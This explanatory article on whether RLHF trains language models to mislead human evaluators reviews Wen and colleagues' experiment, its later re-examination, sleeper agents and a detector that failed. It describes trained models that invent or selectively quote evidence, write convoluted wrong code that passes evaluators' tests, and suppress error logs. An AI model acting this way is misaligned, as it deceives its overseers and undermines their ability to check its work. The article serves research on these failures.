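# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback teach models to mislead evaluators? The experimental evidence

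## How training on human feedback can reward a convincing wrong answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is appealing because nobody has to define a good answer in advance. People compare answers and say which they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones.

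People can reward only what they notice. If an evaluator (any person or model that decides whether an output is correct) accepts a wrong answer because it looks right, training counts that answer as a success and makes similar answers more likely. A model trained this way may get better at the task, or it may get better at appearing to do it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the second outcome in an experiment with time-limited readers and programmers. Others have since disputed this finding.

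### From ratings to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the technique on Atari games and simulated robots. Their main idea was to separate learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. For language models, the process has three steps.

1. **Collect ratings.** People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, or they mark single answers as right or wrong.
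2. **Train a reward model.** This is a second model that learns to predict the ratings and so can score outputs in place of people. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the real ones.
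3. **Optimise the policy.** The policy is the model that developers actually want to improve. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as.

Developers use a reward model because people don't have time to rate everything the policy does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same research, describes using about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. One person could make those comparisons in less than an hour, but the policy trained for about 70 hours of simulated time, so most of the behaviour that earned reward was never seen by a person. Developers can also replace the human raters in step 1 with an AI judge. The policy can then earn reward by fooling the judge instead of a person, but the rest of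 the pipeline stays the same.

The same post describes the best-known early case of a fooled evaluator. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people rating the video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Two years later, Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, gave a more general warning about this kind of incident in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error is very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure over short periods, and that "persuading me" is easier to measure this way than "helping me figure out what's true". He expected people to keep fixing their measures until the fixes became too complicated for humans to reason about. In the comments, he imagined AI systems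 built to do whatever leads to videos that people rate as acceptable, with the videos still looking fine after things had gone badly wrong. He also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. All of this was conjecture, and neither the essay nor the robot hand shows how often training rewards language models for convincing wrong answers.

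### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that loose talk about "reward" runs together.

Developers want the model's answers to be truly correct, a standard called the oracle reward. Establishing correctness typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much to do throughout training. In practice, developers can collect human verdicts from individual people in a hurry, who take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and are prone to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The policy is optimised against a third measure, the training proxy, which is normally the score from a reward model fitted to human verdicts.

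Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Most of the classic cases exploit only the measure and don't deceive anyone who looks at the result. In one, a boat in a video game kept circling to hit the same target instead of finishing the course. In another, a summarising model trained on a word-overlap score produced summaries that people could barely read. A person who sees such a summary can reject it.

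A policy that exploits the reward model will mislead human evaluators only if the exploit also works on them, and the policy never observes their verdicts during training. Wen and colleagues expect that it can, because the reward model learned from human verdicts and may have picked up human weaknesses. If raters fall for confident rhetoric, the reward model will tend to score it highly, and a policy tuned to that score will produce arguments that work on people too. But the exploit may also fail to carry over, since a reward model has quirks that no person shares. A rising training score therefore can't establish whether human evaluators are being misled. Researchers have to show people the outputs and compare their verdicts with gold labels, the reference verdicts on what is correct.

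### Three ways to raise approval

The approval rate is the share of outputs that an evaluator accepts as correct. It breaks down exactly:

A = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Here A is the approval rate, p is the share of outputs that are correct, h is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts, and f is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts. The first term is the share of all outputs that are correct and accepted, and the second is the share that are wrong and accepted. The formula is elementary probability, and statisticians have long used it for medical tests and other imperfect instruments. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives it for AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship".

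Suppose a policy is right half the time (p = 0.5), and an evaluator accepts 70% of its correct outputs (h = 0.7) and 40% of its wrong ones (f = 0.4). Approval is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. If training raises only f, to 0.65, approval rises to 0.675, but the policy is still right half the time. The table shows two better ways to reach the same approval rate. The error rate in its last column is the share of all outputs that the evaluator misjudges, p·(1 − h) + (1 − p)·f.

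| What training changed | p | h | f | Approval | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.550 | 0.350 |
| More outputs are correct | 0.917 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.308 |
| Correct outputs are easier to recognise | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Wrong outputs are more convincing | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.475 |

Approval alone cannot tell the last three rows apart. Gold labels can.

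A standard correction for an imperfect evaluator, introduced by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and recommended by Lee and colleagues for AI judges, solves the identity for p, giving p = (A − f) / (h − f). The correction works when h and f describe the outputs under review, but training can change those outputs so that the earlier measurements no longer apply. If h = 0.7 and f = 0.4 were measured before training and approval was 0.675 afterwards, the formula would give an estimate that the policy was right 92% of the time, while the true figure in the example is 50%. An evaluator's error rates depend on the model being evaluated, so they need to be measured again after the model changes.

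The identity also gives the strength of the incentive to be right. With h and f held fixed, each extra point of correctness adds (h − f) points of approval. In the example, this is 0.3 points at the start but only 0.05 once f reaches 0.65, so a policy rewarded for approval then gains little from getting the answer right.

The false positive rate can rise after training even if no individual wrong answer becomes more persuasive. If training teaches the model to answer the easy questions correctly, the remaining wrong answers will come from harder questions, where errors are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

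### Why optimisation reaches for the false positive rate

This can happen even if the reward model does not score wrong answers above right ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealisation of step 3, in which training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Any trait over-represented among high-scoring answers therefore becomes more common.

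For example, suppose the starting policy answers a single question with the same frequencies as in the example above: 35% of its answers are right and look right, 15% are right but look doubtful, 20% are wrong but look right, and 30% are wrong and look wrong. The reward model gives one point for looking right and nothing for being right, and β is 1. Training raises p from 0.50 to 0.57, h from 0.70 to 0.86, and the false positive rate f from 0.40 to 0.64. The model is right slightly more often, but its mistakes are much harder to catch. On a question that the policy never gets right, p stays at zero and training only reweights the wrong answers, so f still rises from 0.40 to 0.64.

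The numbers in that illustration are invented, and real training only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models for a bias towards a related failure, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. They took factual questions with a user's error planted in the conversation, generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers per prompt and kept only the top-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. Optimising for a score derived from human judgements can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending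 on which of the answers it already produces score higher. If the starting model almost never produces the flawed kind of answer, there is very little for optimisation to amplify.

Evaluators can miss an error because they read hurriedly or because they cannot see it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse evaluators who observe only part of what a model did. In their simplest example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can run the installation with error messages switched off. An evaluator who rarely suspects this will prefer the clean log of a failed installation to an honest log that shows an error, and RLHF will teach the assistant to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when such feedback leads training away from the best policy, the resulting policy must have at least one of two faults. It may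 lead the evaluator to overestimate its results more than the best policy would, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may sacrifice actual performance to look good, for instance by filling the log with detail that nobody wants. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaved, but such an evaluator would hardly need to look at the outputs. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees follows deterministically from what happened, and the experiments use toy environments.

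### A lenient evaluator or a confused one

Suppose an evaluator's false positive rate, f, has risen from 0.40 to 0.65. The evaluator may have become more willing to approve answers in general, or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. These problems call for different remedies, and distinguishing them requires h, because f is the same in both cases.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, makes the separation precise. It treats the evaluator as someone who says "correct" whenever the evidence for an output passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the usual formulas, here in the notation of the approval identity:

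d′ = z(h) − z(f)  c = −½·(z(h) + z(f))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart right and wrong outputs appear to the evaluator. The criterion, c, is the evaluator's threshold for accepting an output, and a negative value means the threshold is lenient. In the worked example, h stays at 0.70 while f rises to 0.65, and d′ falls from 0.78 to 0.14, so the evaluator is close to guessing. If the evaluator had only become more lenient, d′ would have stayed at 0.78, and they would have accepted about 88% of correct outputs along with 65% of wrong ones.

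If evaluators state how confident they are that an output is correct, instead of answering yes or no, their sensitivity can be calculated from the whole range of their answers. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models tell AI-written text from human text, converts AUC to sensitivity with d′ = √2·z(AUC), which does not depend on where the threshold lies.

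Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction for people who receive advice from an AI. They compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always in the best cases. Discrimination loss is how much worse the person does than this ideal, and reliance loss is how much the ideal decision-maker loses by having to follow the AI at that frequency. Telling people how accurate the AI is may help those who follow it too often. It will do less for those who follow it in the wrong cases, who may need better information or a stronger reason to use what they have.

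However, these measures are calculated from verdicts, which can change because the outputs changed. In the reweighting illustration, h rose to 0.86 and f to 0.64, which puts d′ at 0.73, hardly below where it began. The evaluator's standard stayed the same, but more answers, both right and wrong, looked good enough to meet it. In these measures, that looks like a more lenient evaluator. To distinguish the two, the same people can judge outputs from the original and the trained model without knowing which is which, so that any general change in their leniency affects both. Wen and colleagues did not tell their evaluators which model had produced each output.

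### Misleading without meaning to

The reweighting argument doesn't require a model to intend to mislead anyone, and would apply even to a process with no beliefs or aims. Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception that also doesn't require intent, the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, and contrast it with work that includes intention in the definition. Wen and colleagues call their phenomenon "unintended sophistry", or U-Sophistry, where "unintended" describes the developers, who used ordinary training and did not set out to produce a misleading model, rather than the model itself. An increase in the false positive rate is evidence that outputs mislead, but showing that a model intends to mislead would take different evidence, for instance that it represents the right answer internally and picks the wrong one because of the effect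 on the evaluator.

Two other experimental set-ups include misleading advice by design. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and again a judge decides. The adviser can be a person or a model, and can often read a source text that the judge cannot see or can see only in quotations (information asymmetry). An adviser assigned the wrong answer tries to win with it because the experimenter told it to. These studies therefore measure how far such an adviser can mislead a judge, but they don't show whether ordinary training on approval would produce one.

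## The 2024 experiment with time-limited readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training alone would produce a misleading model. They trained small language models on a reading task and a programming task, and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. The human evaluation took 150 hours. The paper came out in September 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2025.

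People approved more of the models' outputs after training, but the models were hardly any better at either task. People also accepted far more of the wrong outputs than before.

### Unintended and intended sophistry

The counterpart to U-Sophistry, the paper's subject, is intended sophistry, or I-Sophistry, which is misleading behaviour that researchers deliberately induce through training examples, rewards or prompts to study it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) used training examples to create "sleeper agents", models that write subtly vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Denison and colleagues (2024) used flawed rewards that steered a model towards known kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery. Sharma and colleagues (2023) came closest to the unintended case because their main experiments used natural prompts, but in their tests with human subjects they told the model to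 deceive people.

One can accept all of these results and still doubt that normal training produces the same behaviour. Addressing that doubt requires an experiment with a reward, training data and prompts that a developer might plausibly use. Wen and colleagues say that theirs qualifies. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, partly because the experiment's code cut off most of each reading passage during training.

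### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each question originally had four options, and three to five people with no time limit determined which was correct. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the wrong answer that had received the most votes, so the wrong option was always tempting. The model had to choose an answer and write an argument for it, but only the choice counted towards correctness.

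The programming task used APPS, a benchmark of difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem comes with a description, a reference solution and an average of 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the correct one. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. For the programming task, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on solutions to 2,148 APPS problems. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. These fine-tuned versions are the initial models, the baseline for every comparison. The researchers then optimised them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for the last step of RLHF, on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming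 problems.

### What the training rewarded

The researchers trained the reading model twice from the same starting point, using a different reward model each time. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. People or GPT-4 had written the arguments, and the evaluators, who came from another debate study, had worked without a time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to a prompt they enter and pick the better one. These votes are closer to the feedback that developers collect in practice, but most don't involve checking an answer against a long text.

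The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, people checking programs relied heavily on writing simple tests, without large numbers or long strings, and wrote 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. They counted a test as simple if many programs from the initial model could pass it.

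They later compared this reward with their evaluators' verdicts and found a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between two human evaluators was 0.63, so the two simple tests predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human verdicts.

Rewarding programs for passing simple tests imitates the evaluators well, since they often judged programs by running a few simple tests. But it isn't RLHF in the strict sense, because it doesn't use a reward model trained on human ratings. The similarity between the reward and the evaluators' checks also makes the programming result less surprising. In the reading task, the policy had to exploit a learned reward model in a way that carried over to people it had never encountered.

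### The evaluators and their pay

The researchers hired 45 readers through Upwork, a freelancing website. All were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. After each reader judged ten arguments as a trial, the researchers dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model had written, and kept 35.

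For the programming task, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and gave each of them ten trial programs. They dropped those who submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's or who were careless, for example by writing tests in the wrong input format. The ten who remained all had experience with Python, and some had competed in programming contests. The interface blocked copying so they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. If anything, this screening should have made both groups harder to fool than the anonymous users who supply much of the feedback on chatbots.

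Readers saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Programmers saw the problem and the program, had ten minutes, and could run the program on inputs they chose. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the initial or the trained model, and none judged the same question twice.

Evaluators gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only answers above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as rejection.

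Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for any other verdict. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong verdict at 75% and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence. The programmers' scheme encourages them to overstate their confidence, because someone flipping a coin would expect $5 per program by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

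### What a reader can check in three minutes

If a token is about three-quarters of an English word and a person reads 250 words a minute, the passage is about 3,750 words long and takes 15 minutes to read. A reader would get through only about a fifth of it in three minutes.

Readers also use part of that time to read the model's argument. The argument shown in the study's screenshot of the reading interface is about 160 words long, which leaves time for roughly 590 words of the passage, or about a sixth. A reader skimming at 500 words a minute would still cover only a little over a third.

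The evaluators didn't have time to check an answer by reading the whole text. They had to search for the relevant part, and the model's argument was the obvious guide to where it was. They could use a quotation in the argument both as evidence and to find that part faster.

Wen and colleagues defend the time limit by saying that earlier studies did the same. They also point out that much of the feedback companies rely on comes from untrained users who may spend about a minute on a judgement. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of hurried feedback, but a poor model of a reviewer who reads the source.

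### Approval, errors and false positives

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each comparison. The error rate is again the share of all outputs that evaluators misjudged.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
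| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, which Chandna and colleagues read as a drop from about 52% to about 50%. The model was choosing between two answers, so its accuracy was close to chance both before and after training.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, which keeps the difficulty the same. To get enough of these, the researchers drew 200 of the 250 questions from cases where the models were both right or both wrong, balanced between the two kinds of case. The other 50 came from cases where only one model was right. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and error for the full range of questions.

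If the balance was even, each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. With one verdict per output, the margin of error on each rise would be about 13 points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. The initial reading model also scored 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, which gives some idea of how much the figure depends on the questions and people involved.

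The error rate of 58.5% is the strangest number in the table because it is worse than chance. Guessing would have been wrong half the time, so these evaluators would have done better by ignoring the passage and the argument. To do consistently worse than chance, people must be relying on something misleading. If the trained model was right half the time, evaluators accepted its wrong answers about 17 points more often than its right ones. With a sample of this size, chance could account for several of those points, so the safest conclusion is that the evaluators did no better than guessing.

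The changes in the table also show where the extra approval came from. Accepting an output always raises approval, but it raises error if the output is wrong and lowers error if it is right. By the approval identity, the change in the share of wrong but accepted outputs equals half of (change in approval + change in error − change in correctness). For the general reward, this is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so almost all of the rise came from wrong outputs.

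By the same calculation, if correctness stayed flat, the whole rise in programming came from wrong programs. For the task-specific reward, on the same assumption, accepted wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while accepted right answers fell by 4.8. Training with that reward seems to have made the model's wrong answers more convincing and its right answers less convincing.

The evaluators' confidence also changed after RLHF. Readers were fully confident in more wrong answers. Programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, even though the pay scheme favoured claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program bug-free.

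### How the wrong answers persuaded readers

The researchers read the arguments alongside the evaluators' comments and found that both the initial and the trained model made up evidence. The initial model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's looked more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, the initial model switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and an evaluator noticed. The trained model argued for the same wrong answer throughout.

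One question asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, would do. The correct answer was that it could improve publications overall, but both models chose the other option, that publishers would have more funds. In the arguments Wen and colleagues reproduce, the initial model argued in general terms that publishers would save money and attract more authors. The trained model presented what looked like long quotations from the passage, with named economists and an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

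Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated. The evaluator commented that they were "in the article", and if that is right, the model selected real evidence instead of inventing it. Either way, the figures don't support the answer, because they concern the benefit to a national economy and the question was about publishers' funds. A reader could have noticed this without finding the quotation in the passage, but precise numbers and named experts make an argument look as if someone has already checked it.

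Selective quotation is harder to catch than invention, because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it in the text. In another case, the question was whether characters in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens. The correct answer was robots, but both models chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story in support. The evaluator rejected the initial model's quotation as irrelevant but accepted the trained model's as the evidence needed.

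### How the wrong programs passed

The programming model wrote no arguments for its answers, so only the code itself could persuade evaluators. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The researchers found wrong programs from the trained model that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although training had never included those tests.

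In one problem, the program receives a list of 1s and −1s and must determine, for various stretches of the list, whether rearranging the whole list could make that stretch add up to zero. The initial model's program sorted the list and used a short helper function called "check", which looked only at the two ends of each stretch. The function's clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model wrote a single block of nested loops and conditions with a running total. The evaluator had trouble following it and tested it instead, and it passed every test they tried. Although this program was more convincing, it passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

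The same pattern appeared across the trained model's wrong programs, which on average had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many paths a program can take. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that training rewarded the model for handling simple cases and it learned to handle them. Some of its wrong programs were closer to correct. On a problem about counting words in a text, the initial model's program passed none of the APPS tests, while the trained model's passed 26.8% of them and all four of the evaluator's. The all-or-nothing standard counts both programs as equally wrong. An evaluator who accepts the better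 one has still made a mistake, but partly because the program improved on the kinds of cases they tested.

### Checks on the evaluators

To check whether a few gullible people had produced the results, the researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models' outputs. The rate was higher on the trained model's outputs for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The p-values for the average increase, which give the probability of an increase at least this large if training had no effect, were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming result only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05, as one might expect with ten evaluators.

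Evaluators do not appear to have put less effort into judging the trained model's outputs. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Both averages were close to the ten-minute limit, so the study can't show whether more time would have helped.

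### Training on correctness instead

To test whether the imperfect rewards were to blame, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness itself as the reward. The reading model earned reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. Evaluators then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

With an accurate reward, the same algorithm increased correctness, which suggests that the training code worked. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the human-like rewards. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of reward caused the models to mislead people more.

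The control is more informative for programming than for reading. The reading reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training didn't encourage the model to improve its arguments. Evaluators generally found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection. This keeps the false positive rate down, but a model with unconvincing arguments isn't much use. In programming, the reward covered everything the evaluator saw, and evaluators became more confident, with confidence that matched their accuracy more closely.

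### A detector that failed

Developers often catch reward hacking by looking at a few outputs. Wen and colleagues point out that this won't work if the outputs mislead the developers too. They therefore also tried a method that examines the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had built one to catch sleeper agents, using two examples in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting one example's activations from the other's gives a direction inside the network, and the probe scores each new output by its position along that direction. On flawed programs written by a sleeper agent, this method reached an AUC of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

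Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activations and searching through many settings for the best result. The method still worked on the sleeper agent, but even the best version was little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. They conclude that a detector's success against planted flaws is a poor guide to whether it will catch misleading outputs that arise from ordinary training.

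That conclusion seems right as a warning about benchmarks, but the result doesn't explain why the probe failed. A sleeper agent has learned to behave differently when a trigger is present, and its activations may differ sharply between the two cases. A model that writes a wrong program after RLHF may have no such internal difference, because it may not represent the program as wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to find. It is also possible that the model does represent the error, but in a form this probe can't detect.

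### The limits that Wen and colleagues state

The experiment covers only questions about long passages and algorithmic programming. Wen and colleagues expect similar results for open-ended questions and everyday software engineering, because human feedback has the same weaknesses there, but they didn't test this. They also asked evaluators only whether each output was correct. More detailed feedback, such as marking which sentence or line is wrong, might be harder to exploit.

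The researchers didn't vary the evaluators' skill. All the readers were experienced native speakers and all the programmers knew Python well, and the researchers say that people with more or less skill might give different results. Each task had a single time limit. The experiment therefore can't show how specialists would have done, or how the same people would have done with an hour and the whole passage.

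## The re-examination of that experiment and its authors' reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally set out to repeat the study with AI feedback in place of human feedback, and they began by running the code that Wen and colleagues had released. The trained model behaved so oddly that they looked for the cause. They concluded that flaws in the reading experiment had left the model with almost no way to earn reward by being right.

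They published their findings on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and that version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. A version without the reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared in the 2026 blog post track of ICLR, the conference that published the original paper.

Both sides agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in products optimised on their users' ratings, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF, where developers train on the ratings of hired annotators.

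### A model that kept choosing the same letter

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

They then noticed that the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The initial model that came with the code already chose B for 88.5% of questions, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

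If the correct answers are split evenly between A and B, a model that always chooses B is right half the time without considering the question. As with an adviser in a consultancy, only its arguments can get better or worse.

The models that people judged in the original study may have been less extreme, since the paper's examples include trained models choosing A as well as B. But Wen and colleagues trained two reading models, and a few hand-picked examples can't show how often either one chose each letter.

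### How little the models could read

QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to at most 482 tokens, or roughly 360 English words. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was less than an eighth of that.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions of each story, along with the question and both options. They asked it to choose an answer based on the full story, then judge whether the shortened version contained enough to establish that answer unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the shortened version insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. It chose the correct answer from the full story for 95% and 92% of the questions, respectively, so it could do the task, but its judgments probably include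 some mistakes.

"Unambiguously" is also a strict standard, since the opening of a story can make one answer more likely without settling the question. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time. Wen and colleagues report that correctness rose in a control experiment that rewarded correctness directly, and they don't mention giving the control longer passages. If the passages were the same length, the policy could learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from the opening of the story or the wording of the options, so it had some room to improve, but not much.

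Both reward models used in the reading task had even less information because they received none of the story. They scored each output using only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

### Why persuasion was the only way to earn more reward

The approval identity shows what these limits do to training. Treat the reward model as the evaluator, and a high score as acceptance:

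A = p·h + (1 − p)·f

If the policy can't find the answers, p stays near 0.5 and approval becomes (h + f) / 2. The policy can then raise approval only by getting more answers accepted, right or wrong. Because it can't tell which of its answers are right, it can't improve its arguments for those answers alone, so anything it learns that raises h will tend to raise f too.

Giving the policy the full story wouldn't have solved the problem, because the reward model would still have had no way to check the answers. An evaluator that can't tell right from wrong accepts both at the same rate, s. Then h = f = s, and the identity reduces to:

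A = p·s + (1 − p)·s = s

The reward no longer depends on correctness. A policy that went from 50% to 100% correct would get no extra reward, but a more convincing style would raise its reward on every question.

In practice, h was probably a little higher than f. The arguments that the task-specific reward model learned from may have been better when they defended the right answer. A reward model can learn to recognise the features of those better arguments, but a policy can then imitate those features when arguing for a wrong answer.

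This is enough to explain why reward rose but accuracy didn't, even if RLHF doesn't favour persuasion in general. It also fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the trained model invented evidence in its arguments. The policy had little of the story to quote from, and the reward model couldn't penalise it for making up quotations.

### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then tried to fix the experiment. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process 128,000 tokens. They also asked the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original policy had stated its answer first and then argued for it.

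With the fixes in place, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, and the model now chose the two letters about equally often.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format. Chandna and colleagues describe a training curve that rises from 36% to 70%, but a model guessing between two options should score 50%. They report that early in training some responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, which would explain a score below chance. The rise from around 50% to around 70% is better evidence that the model learned to answer the questions.

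The prompts for the rerun also add a description of a system that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story exactly and unverified if it doesn't. They tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations, and they tell the policy that it will lose points for them. Inventing evidence was one of the main ways the original model misled readers, so this check would discourage it even if the model's reading did not improve.

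The rerun therefore tests RLHF with an unusually well-informed evaluator, which has the whole story and a guide to which quotations are real. The human evaluators in the original study also had the whole story, but only three minutes to use it. The rerun shows that training can reward correctness when the evaluator can check the answers. It does not show what happens when the evaluator can check only some of them, which is the situation the original study was meant to represent.

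It also covers only one of the three set-ups, since Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They expect the task-specific reward to have had the same problem, because that reward model was also trained without the story. That diagnosis seems right, but nobody has tested what happens once the problem is fixed.

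The biggest gap in Chandna and colleagues' re-examination is that no people judged the outputs. They defend this by arguing that a model generally has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72% and evaluators still accept 70% of right answers, but the share of wrong answers they accept (the false positive rate) rises from 40% to 65%. Wrong answers that were accepted would fall slightly, from 20% to 18% of all outputs. Evaluators would be better off overall, but they would catch only 35% of wrong answers, down from 60%. We can't tell from an accuracy curve whether this happened.

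### An ablation that complicates the diagnosis

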